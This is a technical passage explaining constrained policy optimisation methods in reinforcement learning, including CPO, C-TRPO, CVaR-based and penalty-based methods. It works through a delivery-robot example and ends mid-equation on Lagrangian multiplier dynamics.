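An algorithm that has to respect a limit during training must predict an update's effect before making it. Its data come from the current policy π, but the new policy π′ will visit different states. Trust region methods keep π′ close enough to π for predictions based on the old data to remain useful. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (Schulman, Levine and colleagues, 2015) developed one such method, TRPO, for ordinary MDPs with no separate safety rule, and CPO extends it.

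TRPO relies on the advantage A(s, a), which is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following π, minus the expected return from following π all along. If the delivery robot takes the shortcut half the time, its expected return is 8, so the shortcut has an advantage of 2 and the road has an advantage of −2. The gain from switching to π′ is then

J(π′) − J(π) = E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ),

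where the average is over the states that π′ visits and the actions it takes there. The algorithm doesn't know which states π′ will visit, so it uses the states in its existing data from π. This gives a surrogate, an estimate of the new policy's return that needs no new data. At π itself the surrogate has the right value and the right gradient, but it can become inaccurate as π′ moves away.

Schulman and colleagues prove that the true return of π′ is at least the surrogate's prediction minus

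C × (the largest KL divergence between the two policies in any state), with C = 4εγ/(1 − γ)²,

where ε is the largest advantage in absolute value. An algorithm that maximises this lower bound at every update never makes the policy worse, provided that it knows the advantages exactly. But the penalty on divergence is enormous. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, C is 3,960, so an update that changes the policy by a KL divergence of 0.01 in some state would have to promise a gain of almost 40.

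To allow larger steps, TRPO replaces the penalty with a hard limit δ on the KL divergence. The limit applies to the average over visited states, because a separate limit for every state would be impractical. In Schulman and colleagues' simulated robot experiments, with δ = 0.01, TRPO solved every task. An older method that used a fixed penalty weight instead did well on the two easier tasks but never learned to hop or walk forward.

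Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) explain in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that it is hard to find one penalty weight that works across different problems, or even throughout training on a single problem. Their own algorithm, PPO, nevertheless drops the hard limit. The best version, which clips the objective, averaged a normalised score of 0.82 across seven robot tasks, against at most 0.74 for versions with a KL penalty. So designers have to choose between limits and penalties even when they are only setting the step size.

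TRPO's objective contains only the reward, and its trust region limits how far each update moves the policy, whether or not the new policy is safe. Suppose the delivery robot starts at p = 0.1, inside its cost limit, and each update raises the return as much as it can within a KL divergence of 0.01 from the old policy. Then p rises to 0.145, 0.197 and 0.255. The third update stays within the trust region but takes p past 0.2, which puts the robot over its cost limit. Further updates move p towards 1.

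### Predicting the cost of an untried policy

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (CPO; Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) adds the missing limit. Ideally, each update would pick the policy with the highest return among those in the trust region that satisfy J_C ≤ d, but this requires the expected cost of policies that have never been run. Achiam, Held and colleagues therefore build a surrogate for cost in the same way as for return, using the cost advantage A_C(s, a), and then bound its error.

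A small example shows where the error comes from. Suppose harm occurs only if an agent chooses a risky action at both of two steps. The old policy chooses it with probability 0.1 at each step, so the probability of harm is 0.01. The new policy chooses it with probability 0.2 at each step, which raises the probability of harm to 0.04, but the surrogate estimate is only 0.03. The surrogate adds the effects of changing each choice separately but omits the extra effect of changing both, because it uses the old policy's probabilities for the state the agent is in at the second step.

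To bound this error in general, let x_π(s) be the discounted share of time that policy π spends in state s. The derivation has three steps:

1. The surrogate averages A_C over x_π where it should use x_π′. The resulting error in J_C is at most ε_C × Σ|x_π′(s) − x_π(s)|/(1 − γ). Here ε_C measures how much the new policy's choice of action changes expected cost in the state where it matters most, if the agent follows the old policy afterwards.
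2. The shares of time cannot change much if the policy doesn't. Achiam and colleagues prove that Σ|x_π′(s) − x_π(s)| is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average total variation distance between the two policies. In each state, this distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities. For a robot that goes from p = 0.5 to p = 0.2, it is 0.3.
3. A standard result, Pinsker's inequality, says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2), which brings in the quantity that trust regions control.

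Together these steps give

J_C(π′) ≤ J_C(π) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) + (√2 γε_C/(1 − γ)²) √KL,

where the averages are over states that the old policy visits. The factor 1 − γ appears squared because the error adds up over the whole future, and so do the effects of a changed action on which states the agent visits.

A matching lower bound holds for the return. Both bounds use the average divergence over visited states, whereas the TRPO theorem uses the maximum over all states. In practice, TRPO limits the average, so the new bounds are closer to the algorithm people run.

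### The guaranteed update and its replacement

These bounds give an update that maximises the lower bound on the return over all policies, while keeping the upper bound on the cost within d. If the first policy is feasible, the update guarantees that every later policy is feasible and that the return never falls. Both bounds include a term that grows with √KL, so the update penalises divergence in the objective and in the constraint.

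The penalties are so large that the policy would hardly change. With γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the coefficient of √KL in the cost bound is about 1,400. If the current policy is one unit below its limit, an update that leaves the predicted cost unchanged can have a KL divergence of at most 0.0000005, about 20,000 times smaller than the usual trust region of 0.01.

Achiam and colleagues therefore did what TRPO had done, and replaced the penalties on divergence with a hard trust region to allow larger steps. The CPO update is:

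maximise J(π_k) + E[A(s, a)]/(1 − γ)
subject to J_C(π_k) + E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) ≤ d
and average KL(π‖π_k) ≤ δ,

where π_k is the current policy. For the delivery robot, the first two updates are the same as before, to p = 0.145 and p = 0.197. The third stops at p = 0.2, where the cost constraint binds. The robot lands exactly on its limit because each episode has only one action, so there are no later states for the surrogate to get wrong.

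### How loose the guarantee is

In longer episodes the surrogate can be wrong, and the new policy may exceed the limit. Putting KL = δ into the bound gives the worst case:

J_C(π_{k+1}) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε_C/(1 − γ)².

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε_C = 0.1, the last term is

0.1414 × 0.99 × 0.1/0.0001 ≈ 140.

So the theorem allows the new policy to exceed its limit by about 140 units. If the cost is at most 1 per step, as it is when the designer counts unsafe steps, no policy can have a discounted cost of more than 1/(1 − γ) = 100, so the bound rules out nothing. Achiam and colleagues used δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.995 in their experiments, and with the same ε_C the allowed excess is about 560. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10.

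The bound is a worst case, and the typical error is likely to be far smaller. It applies to each update separately, so the permitted excess does not build up across updates. The bound supports the abstract's claim of near-constraint satisfaction at each iteration, but not the stronger claim, in the paper's discussion of related work, that CPO guarantees constraint satisfaction throughout training. The penalised update would guarantee that, but CPO does not use it.

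Even the loose bound holds only if the algorithm knows the current policy's true expected cost and true advantages and solves the update exactly. In practice, it estimates the cost and advantages from a batch of experience. If the cost estimate is 3 units too low, the new policy can be 3 units further over the limit. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization*, note that neither CPO nor their own extension of it accounts for this estimation error. *ProSh* makes the broader criticism that such trust-region methods give no formal guarantee that an update is safe, even late in training.

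The theory also does not carry over to limits on the undiscounted long-run average cost, because the bound grows to infinity as γ approaches 1. In *ACPO*, Agnihotri, Jain and Luo (2024) argue that such averages often suit safety better, since discounting favours policies that are safe in the short term. They derive a bound that replaces 1/(1 − γ) with a constant that depends on how quickly the agent's state stops depending on where it started.

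### Computing the update

For a neural network with thousands of parameters, even the CPO update is too expensive to solve exactly. Achiam and colleagues simplify it for small steps. Let x be the change in the parameters, g the gradient of the predicted return, b the gradient of the predicted cost, and c = J_C(π_k) − d the current excess over the limit, which is negative for a policy within it. Near the current policy, return and cost are roughly linear in x. The KL divergence is zero at x = 0 and so is its gradient, so its leading term is quadratic, with a matrix of second derivatives H. The problem becomes:

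maximise gᵀx subject to c + bᵀx ≤ 0 and ½xᵀHx ≤ δ.

Geometrically, the trust region is an ellipsoid around the current parameters, and the cost limit is a flat boundary that may cut through it. The solution has the form

x = (1/κ) H⁻¹(g − νb),

with one multiplier κ for the trust region and another, ν, for the cost limit. The algorithm finds them by solving the dual problem, in which the multipliers are the only unknowns. A problem with thousands of unknowns thus shrinks to one with two, and for a single cost limit there is an explicit formula. Inverting H would be impractical, so CPO follows TRPO in using the conjugate gradient method, which approximates products such as H⁻¹g without computing the inverse.

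Consider a policy with two parameters, with H equal to the identity matrix and δ = 0.005, so that a step can be at most 0.1 long. Let g = (3, 4) and b = (0, 1), which means that both parameters affect the return but only the second affects the cost. The update then depends on how close the policy is to its limit:

| Current expected cost | Change in the two parameters | Weight ν on the cost gradient |
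|---|---|---|
| 0.08 or more below the limit | +0.06, +0.08 | 0 |
| 0.06 below | +0.08, +0.06 | 1.75 |
| At the limit | +0.10, 0 | 4 |
| 0.05 above | +0.087, −0.05 | 5.73 |
| More than 0.10 above | 0, −0.10 (recovery step) | None, as the step ignores the return |

When the policy's cost is far below the limit, CPO takes the same step as TRPO. As the cost nears the limit, the step turns away from the direction that raises cost. If the cost is above the limit, CPO lowers it by the required amount and uses the rest of the trust region to improve the return.

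The formula for x contains the vector g − νb, which is the gradient of J − νJ_C, the objective of a designer who penalises each unit of cost by ν. So CPO also subtracts a weighted cost gradient, and one cannot tell from a single update whether CPO computed the weight or a designer guessed it. In CPO, the designer fixes the limit, and the algorithm computes whatever weight makes the next step meet it. In the delivery robot's first two updates the weight is 0. In the third it jumps to 40, the penalty at which a bump exactly cancels the shortcut's advantage.

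CPO solves for ν at every update, whereas a standard Lagrangian method adjusts its multiplier gradually. In the Lagrangian method that Achiam and colleagues built for comparison, a policy 5 units over the limit raises the multiplier by only 0.05 per update. CPO can react immediately, but it calculates ν from the latest batch's estimates of c, g and b, so sampling error in that batch directly affects the next step.

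The linear and quadratic approximations can be inaccurate, so CPO checks the computed step with a backtracking line search. The search shortens the step until sample estimates of the original surrogate cost and KL divergence are both within their limits. This corrects errors in the approximations but not in the surrogate, because the search reuses the old data and never runs the new policy to measure its actual cost.

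Sometimes the current policy is so far over the limit that no step within the trust region can bring it back, as in the last row of the table. CPO then takes a recovery step,

x = −√(2δ/(bᵀH⁻¹b)) H⁻¹b,

which lowers the predicted cost as far as the trust region allows, before another line search. Recovery can take several updates, and the worst-case bound does not cover them, since it applies only when the constrained problem has a solution. Achiam and colleagues give this step for a single limit, which is all that their experiments needed.

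### Building in a margin

Because the bound is loose, the estimates are noisy and the solver is approximate, Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety margin. In what they call cost shaping, they replace the cost C with a larger one, C⁺ = C + Δ, and apply the limit to C⁺. In their experiments, C is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 elsewhere, and Δ is the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state within the next 5 or 20 steps, depending on the task. They estimate this probability with a small neural network trained alongside the policy. The agent then incurs some cost as it approaches an unsafe state, which gives the algorithm a smoother signal than a cost that appears only on arrival.

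Cost shaping weakens one of the arguments for a stated limit. A limit of 10 on C means at most ten unsafe steps on average, after discounting. A limit of 10 on C⁺ is stricter, but how much stricter depends on a network's predictions. An auditor who wants to know how often the robot enters unsafe states therefore still has to measure C.

The designer must also choose settings other than the limit, including δ, the prediction horizon and the weight on Δ, which was 1 in most tasks and 0.01 in another. For the more complex robots, Achiam and colleagues also had to change how they estimated the cost advantages. With the original setting, the algorithm greatly overestimated how steeply cost responds to the policy parameters and took unsafe steps as a result. Such an error can make a small correction look sufficient when the policy needs a large one. CPO replaces the search for a penalty weight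 with the choice of these settings, and a poor choice can still cause the policy to exceed the limit.

CPO also limits only the average cost, so single episodes can still be dangerous. Tangri and Calliess keep the trust region but limit the probability that an episode's cost exceeds a threshold. Their algorithm bounds this probability using only the mean and variance of the episode's cost. To estimate the variance, it must include the cost so far in the state, as the budget methods do. Its recovery procedure first brings the mean cost within the limit, then reduces the bound on the probability, and pursues reward only when both limits are met.

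CPO kept costs close to the limit in its original experiments but did poorly against Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym. In *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Achiam (2021) describes turning to Lagrangian methods as a result. Other researchers have kept the trust region but changed its shape. CPO defines the region without regard to how close the policy is to its cost limit, and the cost constraint then cuts off part of it. C-TRPO, which Belouadah and colleagues describe, builds the cost limit into the measure of distance between policies, which makes updates more conservative near the limit.

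## Trust regions shaped by the safety limit

In practice, CPO tends to oscillate around its cost limit. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, give two reasons. First, the limit has no effect on an update until the policy is close enough to cross it in one step, so earlier updates don't slow the policy's approach. Second, once the limit does take effect, CPO has to enforce it using noisy estimates of cost.

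The delivery robot can overshoot in this way. At p = 0.197 its expected cost is 0.0197, slightly inside the limit of 0.02. If it estimates its cost from 500 trips, it should see about ten bumps, but seven would not be unusual. Seven bumps give an estimate of 0.014, and CPO then predicts a cost of 0.0198 at p = 0.255, the edge of the trust region. CPO therefore takes the full step, and the true expected cost rises to 0.0255. Later batches will probably show the excess, and CPO will lower p until another low estimate leads it over the limit again.

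*Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (Yang, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2020) introduces PCPO, which takes a full TRPO step towards higher reward and then moves to the nearest policy whose predicted cost is within the limit. In the two-parameter example used for CPO, only the second parameter affects cost and a step can be at most 0.1 long. If the policy is 0.2 above its limit, PCPO changes the parameters by (+0.06, −0.20), which removes the whole predicted excess while still moving the first parameter towards higher return. CPO's recovery step, (0, −0.10), removes only half the excess and is chosen without regard to return. However, PCPO's step leaves the trust region, so its worst-case bound loosens as the excess grows. Projection can also give up reward unnecessarily. If the policy is 0.06 below the limit, PCPO moves by (+0.06, +0.06), while CPO moves by (+0.08, +0.06), which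 has the same predicted cost and a higher predicted return. Across four tasks, Yang and colleagues still report about 15 per cent more reward and 3.5 times fewer violations for PCPO than for the methods they compared it with. As in CPO, the limit has no effect until a step would cross it.

### A distance that grows near the limit

Milosevic and colleagues instead change how the algorithm measures the distance between policies. They call their method constrained TRPO, or C-TRPO. It uses a policy's headroom, h(π) = d − J_C(π), which is the amount by which its expected cost is below the limit, and a convex function φ of the headroom. Two suitable functions are −log h and h log h, whose slopes become infinitely steep as h falls to zero. The gap between φ and its tangent line then gives a measure of distance known as a Bregman divergence. For policies with headroom h₁ and h₂, it is

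D_φ(π₁‖π₂) = φ(h₁) − φ(h₂) − φ′(h₂)(h₁ − h₂).

This is zero when the two policies have the same headroom and positive otherwise. TRPO's averaged KL divergence is also a Bregman divergence, built from the entropy of the policy, so the two add naturally:

D_C(π₁‖π₂) = D_KL(π₁‖π₂) + βD_φ(π₁‖π₂),

where the designer chooses β > 0. If there are several costs, each contributes its own term. The idealised update maximises the predicted return subject to D_C(π_k‖π) ≤ δ. Since D_C grows to infinity as π approaches the limit, the trust region contains only safe policies, whatever the value of δ, and the update needs no separate cost constraint.

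Computing D_C exactly would require the new policy's true expected cost, so the algorithm uses the same prediction as CPO. Let a = E[A_C(s, a)]/(1 − γ) be the predicted change in cost and h the current policy's headroom. The surrogate divergence is

D̄_C(π‖π_k) = average KL(π‖π_k) + β[φ(h − a) − φ(h) + φ′(h)a],

and it is infinite if the predicted cost is over the limit.

With φ = −log h, the bracket equals u − 1 − log u, where u is the fraction of the headroom that the update would leave. At β = 1 and δ = 0.01, no update can use more than about 13.5 per cent of the headroom. The first update therefore moves the delivery robot from p = 0.1 to 0.113, whereas TRPO and CPO would move it to 0.145. The value of p is 0.176 after ten updates and 0.194 after twenty, and it continues to approach 0.2 without reaching it.

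This calculation assumes exact knowledge of the robot's costs. At p = 0.176 the headroom is 0.0024, but a cost estimate from 500 trips has a standard deviation of about 0.006. Approaching the limit slowly cannot prevent violations once the noise exceeds the headroom.

### The practical update

As in CPO, the implementation replaces the predicted return with a linear function of the parameter change x and the divergence with a quadratic one. The trust region becomes

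½xᵀ(H + βφ″(h)bbᵀ)x ≤ δ,

where b is the gradient of the predicted cost, as before. The added term makes the ellipsoid narrower in the direction that changes cost. For φ = −log h, φ″(h) is 1/h², so the ellipsoid narrows as the headroom shrinks. With β = 1, the two-parameter example gives these steps:

| Current expected cost | CPO | C-TRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 10 below the limit | +0.06, +0.08 | +0.060, +0.079 |
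| 1 below | +0.06, +0.08 | +0.073, +0.049 |
| 0.06 below | +0.08, +0.06 | +0.100, +0.0005 |
| 0.05 above | +0.087, −0.05 | 0, −0.10 (recovery step) |

When the cost is 1 below the limit, no step could cross the limit, because a step changes the cost by at most 0.1. The limit therefore has no effect on CPO's steps, but it already changes the direction of C-TRPO's. Close to the limit, C-TRPO moves almost parallel to it.

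The parameter β controls how early the turn begins. As β goes to zero, the barrier term vanishes for every policy with a predicted cost below the limit but stays infinite for those above it. This leaves the ordinary trust region cut off at the limit, which is the region CPO uses. In the experiments, values of β up to 1 did not reduce the return on most tasks, but larger values did.

If the policy exceeds its limit, the divergence is undefined and C-TRPO takes only steps that reduce cost, as CPO does. It resumes optimizing reward only after the cost has fallen to a fraction of the limit, which Milosevic and colleagues set at 80 per cent. With a limit of 25, the cost must fall to 20. This kind of delayed switch is called hysteresis. Without it, a policy that starts out unsafe can get stuck at the limit, where it has almost no headroom. Hysteresis also reduced violations when the researchers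 added it to CPO, so they tested both algorithms with and without it. Even without hysteresis, C-TRPO had a lower cost regret (the excess over the limit summed over all training iterations) than CPO with it.

The researchers chose φ = h log h for these experiments because it performed better than the alternatives. This choice weakens the barrier because the bracket in the surrogate equals h at the limit instead of growing to infinity. Once βh is below δ, an update can therefore reach the predicted limit.

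### What the theorems assume

Two theorems describe C-TRPO when its updates are infinitely small, so that the parameters change continuously. According to the first, a policy that starts within the limit never leaves the safe set, because the same increase in cost counts as a larger distance the closer the policy is to the limit. According to the second, the return converges to that of the best feasible policy. If several feasible policies tie for the highest return, the algorithm ends at the one closest to the starting policy as measured by D_C, and this policy uses no more of the limits than necessary.

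The proofs assume finitely many states and actions, exactly known costs, and parameters that can represent every policy, such as a table with a separate entry for each state and action. Training a robot with a neural network usually violates all three assumptions, because its sensor readings and motor commands vary continuously, its costs are estimated from samples, and a network of fixed size can represent only some policies. Real updates also have a finite size, and a randomly initialised policy may be unsafe before the first update.

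For updates of finite size, Milosevic and colleagues prove only a worst-case bound like CPO's. Any part of δ that the barrier term uses is unavailable for KL divergence, so the bound is somewhat tighter. If the barrier uses half of δ, the possible excess of about 140 calculated for CPO falls to about 99, which is still too large to be useful.

Accurate cost estimates therefore matter in practice. In one experiment, researchers added random noise to the cost estimates for a simulated four-legged robot with a speed limit. Cost regret rose as they added more noise. The final reward fell only slightly at a moderate noise level, so a designer who watched only the reward could miss the problem.

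### A barrier in the update and a barrier in the loss

The logarithmic barrier in *IPO* is part of the objective, so with t = 10 the delivery robot's policy settles at p = 0.175, however long it trains. C-TRPO goes past this point because its objective is the return alone, which still rises with p. Its barrier measures only the distance from the current policy, where both the barrier term and its gradient are zero, so it cannot cancel the reward gradient and create a new stopping point. The barrier makes each step smaller and changes its direction, but leaves the optimum at p = 0.2.

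The two barriers are nevertheless closely related. In the continuous version of C-TRPO with β = 1 and φ = −log h, the robot reaches roughly p = 0.2 − 0.25/t after a long training time t. The optimum in *IPO* has the same formula, except that t is the sharpness the designer chose in advance. So C-TRPO behaves like a barrier method whose barrier sharpens during training. The optima of ever sharper barriers form a path called the central path.

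Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization*, use this idea to move the safety term back into the loss. Their motive is practical, since C-TRPO inherits TRPO's expensive updates and heavy demand for samples. The new algorithm, C3PO, adds a penalty to PPO's loss:

κ · max(0, a − min(h, wh)).

While the policy is within its limit, an update can raise the predicted cost by a fraction w of the headroom without penalty. The researchers set w to 0.05, so a policy with a headroom of 10 can raise its predicted cost by 0.5. As the policy's cost approaches the limit, so does the cost at which the penalty begins. If the policy is over the limit, h is negative, and the penalty disappears only when the predicted cost is back at the limit. With a large enough κ, the penalty effectively limits how much headroom each update can use, and the policy can still approach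 the constrained optimum.

A safety term in the loss need not alter the problem if it changes with the policy. A term that is zero for every feasible policy can also leave the problem unaltered. For example, Belouadah and colleagues add a quadratic term to the loss to speed up the return to safety, and they prove that it preserves the original candidates for a constrained optimum.

These results describe the policy that training moves toward, but they don't guarantee that a particular run reaches it. C3PO ended above its cost limit of 25 on two of eight benchmark tasks, with average costs of about 38 and 53. However, Milosevic and colleagues argue that staying away from the limit early in training can improve the final reward. With neural networks, the boundary of the safe set is curved, and a policy that reaches it too soon may settle at a poor local optimum.

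### Limiting the worst episodes

All these methods limit the average cost, which can hide dangerous episodes. Suppose policy A has a cost of 10 in every episode, while policy B has no cost in nine episodes out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth. Both average 10. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), a measure from finance, tells them apart. It is the mean cost of the worst share α of episodes:

CVaR_α(C) = E[C | C is among the worst α of outcomes].

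For α = 0.1, it is 10 for policy A and 100 for policy B.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, build a limit on CVaR into a trust-region method. Estimating the worst outcomes directly takes many samples, so they assume that the cost return follows a normal distribution. CVaR then depends only on the mean and the standard deviation σ:

CVaR_α = J_C + k_α σ.

Kim and Oh use α = 0.125, which makes k_α about 1.65. Their algorithm trains one network to predict the cost return and another to predict its square, and computes σ from the two predictions. They prove an upper bound on a new policy's CVaR, with a term that grows with the policy's distance from the old one. Like Achiam and colleagues with CPO, they then drop this term to allow larger steps and use a trust region instead. The practical update therefore does not guarantee that the policy stays within the limit, even if costs are normally distributed.

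In three Safety Gym tasks, the CVaR of time spent in hazards was between 0.016 and 0.019 with TRC, against a limit of 0.025. With CPO, which limited only the average, it was between 0.041 and 0.058. Kim and Oh calculated these figures with the formula for a normal distribution, so the evaluation relies on the same assumption as the algorithm. They also tested the policies on a real wheeled robot after training in simulation, and those results don't depend on that assumption. TRC's policy completed ten runs without hitting an obstacle, while CPO's hit one in four of its ten runs. Ten runs are too few to rule out a true failure rate of about one in four for TRC.

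Policy B shows how badly the normal assumption can fail. Its standard deviation is 30, so a normal distribution would put the chance of a cost above 90 at about 0.4 per cent, when the true chance is 10 per cent. Cantelli CPO, the method that Tangri and Calliess call Canary, avoids this assumption by using Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and any threshold ℓ above the mean,

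P(C ≥ ℓ) ≤ σ²/(σ² + (ℓ − μ)²).

For policy B and a threshold of 90, the inequality gives at most 12.3 per cent. To keep the probability of exceeding ℓ below ε, the algorithm requires

(1/ε − 1)σ² ≤ (ℓ − μ)², with μ ≤ ℓ.

If ε = 0.02, the mean must be at least seven standard deviations below the threshold. With a normal distribution, about two would be enough.

To predict how an update will change σ, the algorithm needs to express the squared cost return as a sum over steps. Without discounting, a step with cost c adds c² + 2yc, where y is the cost so far, so the state has to include y. For example, costs of 1 and then 2 add 1 and 8, for a total of 3² = 9.

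The mean and variance also make better use of data when ε is small. In a batch of 1,000 episodes, a CVaR estimate with ε = 0.02 depends on the worst 20 or so, whereas the mean and variance draw on every episode with a cost. Tangri and Calliess prove that, as ε shrinks, the relative error of CVaR estimates grows, while that of their estimate stays bounded if costs are common.

They tested the method with ε = 0.02 on three simulated tasks: an ant-like robot with a limited battery, a robot avoiding hazards, and a walk across a frozen lake. The table gives the percentage of 30 runs in which the average probability of exceeding the threshold was at most 0.02 in the second half of training, followed by the average reward. CPO here limits this probability directly by assigning a cost of 1 to each episode that exceeds the threshold. CVaR-CPO is newer than TRC and does not assume a normal distribution.

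| Method | Ant: runs within limit | Reward | Hazards: runs within limit | Reward | Lake: runs within limit | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no safety rule | 0% | 1,321 | 0% | 69.0 | 0% | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0% | 203 | 0% | 12.1 | 7% | 0.96 |
| CVaR-CPO | 0% | 123 | 87% | 6.4 | 53% | 0.93 |
| Cantelli CPO | 100% | 81 | 87% | 4.0 | 87% | 0.67 |

On every task, Cantelli CPO met the limit at least as reliably as any other method tested, but received less reward than CPO and CVaR-CPO. On the ant task, about 0.2 per cent of its episodes exceeded the threshold, a tenth of what the limit allows.

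The theory explains little of this reliability. Tangri and Calliess prove a worst-case bound on violations during training, but it grows to infinity as the discount factor for costs approaches 1, and their experiments use no discounting. The policies on the ant and hazard tasks also failed to satisfy the Cantelli condition, which required mean costs seven standard deviations below the threshold. Theirs were typically 6.1 and 5.0 below. Most still met the probability limit because the inequality also covers much worse cost distributions than the ones these policies produced. The true rates of exceeding the threshold were about two million and 30,000 times higher than the normal formula predicts. That formula's error should be smaller for TRC, which averages over the worst eighth of episodes and depends less on the extreme tail.

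## The case for penalties in the loss

Each trust-region update needs second-order information about the policy, a conjugate gradient solver and a line search. Adding the safety rule to the loss as a penalty requires none of these. The loss is a single number that any standard optimiser can reduce, and each step takes little more computation than it would without the rule. Trust-region methods also lose most of their guarantees in practice, so their extra computation provides less safety than it would in theory.

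Supporters of penalties also argue that many safety concerns are matters of degree, with no natural place to set a limit. They also point out that when the rule is never to enter a failure state, a large enough penalty provably gives the same behaviour as a constraint.

### A fixed price for harm

The simplest version maximises J(π) − λJ_C(π) with a fixed weight λ and takes only a few lines to add to PPO. Each additional cost adds a term to the loss. According to *IPO*, CPO is harder to extend to several costs.

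A penalty can also match what the designer wants better than a limit does. Suppose the delivery robot's road improves, so that a road delivery earns 9.9 and a shortcut delivery still earns 10. With a limit of 0.02 bumps per trip, the robot still takes the shortcut on one trip in five. This adds an average of 0.02 reward and 0.02 bumps per trip, so the robot accepts one bump for each extra unit of reward. With a penalty of 20 per bump, it would use only the road. For harms such as wear on a joint or discomfort to a passenger, a designer may know roughly how much reward is worth giving up to avoid a given amount of harm, but have no reason to pick one limit over another.

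When the designer does have a limit in mind, λ is hard to choose, because with the original rewards the robot switches from always taking the shortcut to never taking it as λ passes 40. Making λ very large to be safe also multiplies errors in the estimated cost gradient. If that estimate is off by 0.01, a λ of 1,000 turns the error into 10, while the robot's reward gradient is only 4.

### Penalties that depend on the distance to the limit

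Several methods keep the penalty in the loss but make it depend on the excess over the limit, g = J_C(π) − d, which is negative for a policy within the limit. They estimate g from recent data and use PPO's clipped updates, so they don't need second derivatives.

The table compares four of them by the penalty's slope, which is the weight each puts on the cost gradient. For illustration, the overall weight κ is 2 and the shape parameters t, β and α are all 1.

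| Method | Penalty | 5 below the limit | 1 below | At the limit | 1 above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | −(1/t) log(−g) | 0.2 | 1 | Infinite | Undefined |
| P3O | κ max(0, g) | 0 | 0 | Jumps from 0 to 2 | 2 |
| P2BPO | (κ/β) log(1 + e^(βg)) | 0.01 | 0.54 | 1 | 1.46 |
| IP3O | κα(e^(g/α) − 1) below the limit, κg above | 0.01 | 0.74 | 2 | 2 |

IPO's logarithmic barrier penalises a policy most heavily just inside the cost limit and is undefined beyond it. IPO therefore needs a safe starting policy, which a randomly initialised network may not provide. A noisy cost estimate can also make a safe policy appear to exceed the limit. In its original experiments, IPO earned more reward than CPO at a lower cost, but it did less well in later tests. When Belouadah and colleagues compared methods on nine simulated tasks with a cost limit of 25, IPO finished above the limit on eight.

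P3O (penalised proximal policy optimisation) adds no penalty while the policy is within its limit and penalises any excess at a constant weight. This kink lets a fixed penalty reproduce a constrained optimum that an ordinary fine cannot. With κ = 50, the delivery robot gains from raising p until it reaches 0.2. Beyond that, raising p earns reward at a rate of 4 but incurs penalties at a rate of 5, so the best policy is exactly p = 0.2. Any κ above 40 gives the same answer. However, the weight switches on abruptly, so a policy near the limit can receive very different updates from one batch to the next.

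*P2BPO* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2024) smooths the kink in P3O's penalty with a "permeable barrier". Policies slightly inside the limit still receive some penalty, which fades as they move further in. A larger β makes the barrier less permeable and the penalty closer to P3O's. The algorithm also starts with a small overall weight on the penalty and raises it while the policy exceeds its limit.

Dey and colleagues prove that the best value of the penalised objective is at most m ln 2/β below the best constrained return, where m is the number of constraints. The resulting policy may still be unsafe, because the penalised objective can exceed the constrained return if breaking the limit earns more than the penalty takes away. The proof uses an overall weight of 1, at which the delivery robot would take the shortcut every time, so safety depends on the algorithm raising the weight far enough.

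On seven of eight tasks, P2BPO's average cost was at or below the limit of 25, and it earned the most reward of the methods that met the limit. On the eighth, its cost was 27. Meeting the limit could mean earning much less reward. On a task in which a simulated car presses buttons, P2BPO earned a reward of −0.2 at a cost of 24, while IPO earned 6.6 at a cost of 143.

*Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey, 2025) introduces IP3O, an incrementally penalised version of PPO. Its penalty is negative when the policy is within the limit, so the policy receives a bonus for staying safe. The bonus levels off at κα, because an unlimited bonus could make the agent so cautious that it neglects its task.

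Hazra and colleagues state that their method solves the original constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the optimal Lagrange multiplier, which is 40 for the delivery robot. But the bonus can move the optimum. With κ = 80 and α = 0.01, the optimum is at about p = 0.13, where the robot earns 6.5, although it could earn 6.8 within the limit. A second theorem in the paper does allow for an error that grows with κ and α. The bonus in effect creates a safety margin whose size depends on κ and α. In tests on two simulated running robots, α = 0.5 kept costs within the limit at a reasonable reward, while α = 0.1 gave a higher reward but led to frequent violations.

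### A weight that follows the cost

All these methods leave the designer with a weight or a shape parameter to tune. Lagrangian methods instead adjust the weight after each batch of experience:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C − d)),

where η is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

A small invented example shows why this tends to overshoot. Let the limit be 25 and η be 0.2, and suppose that a multiplier of 2 would hold the cost steady. For each unit that the multiplier is below 2, the cost rises by 5 before the next update, and for each unit above 2 it falls by 5. If the cost starts at 20 and the multiplier at 0, the first updates are:

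- Cost 20: max(0, 0 + 0.2 × (−5)) = 0
- Cost 30: 0 + 0.2 × 5 = 1
- Cost 35: 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 3
- Cost 30: 3 + 0.2 × 5 = 4
- Cost 20: 4 + 0.2 × (−5) = 3

The policy breaks the limit at the second update, but the multiplier is then only 1, too low to stop the cost from rising further. The multiplier reaches its peak of 4 after the cost has started to fall. By the fifth update the policy is safe again, but a multiplier of 3 pushes the cost down to 15, well below the limit. The multiplier then drops back to 0 and the cycle repeats. The average cost over a cycle is exactly 25, although half the policies are over the limit.

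In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) explain this with control theory, the study of how to steer a system using measurements of its behaviour. The multiplier is a running total of past excesses, which engineers call integral control. It changes slowly and keeps growing until the excess is gone. The usual convergence proofs require the multiplier to change more slowly than the policy, which makes the delay worse.

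For a policy with one parameter x that changes continuously, the two updates combine into

ẍ + Aẋ + ηg(dg/dx) = 0,

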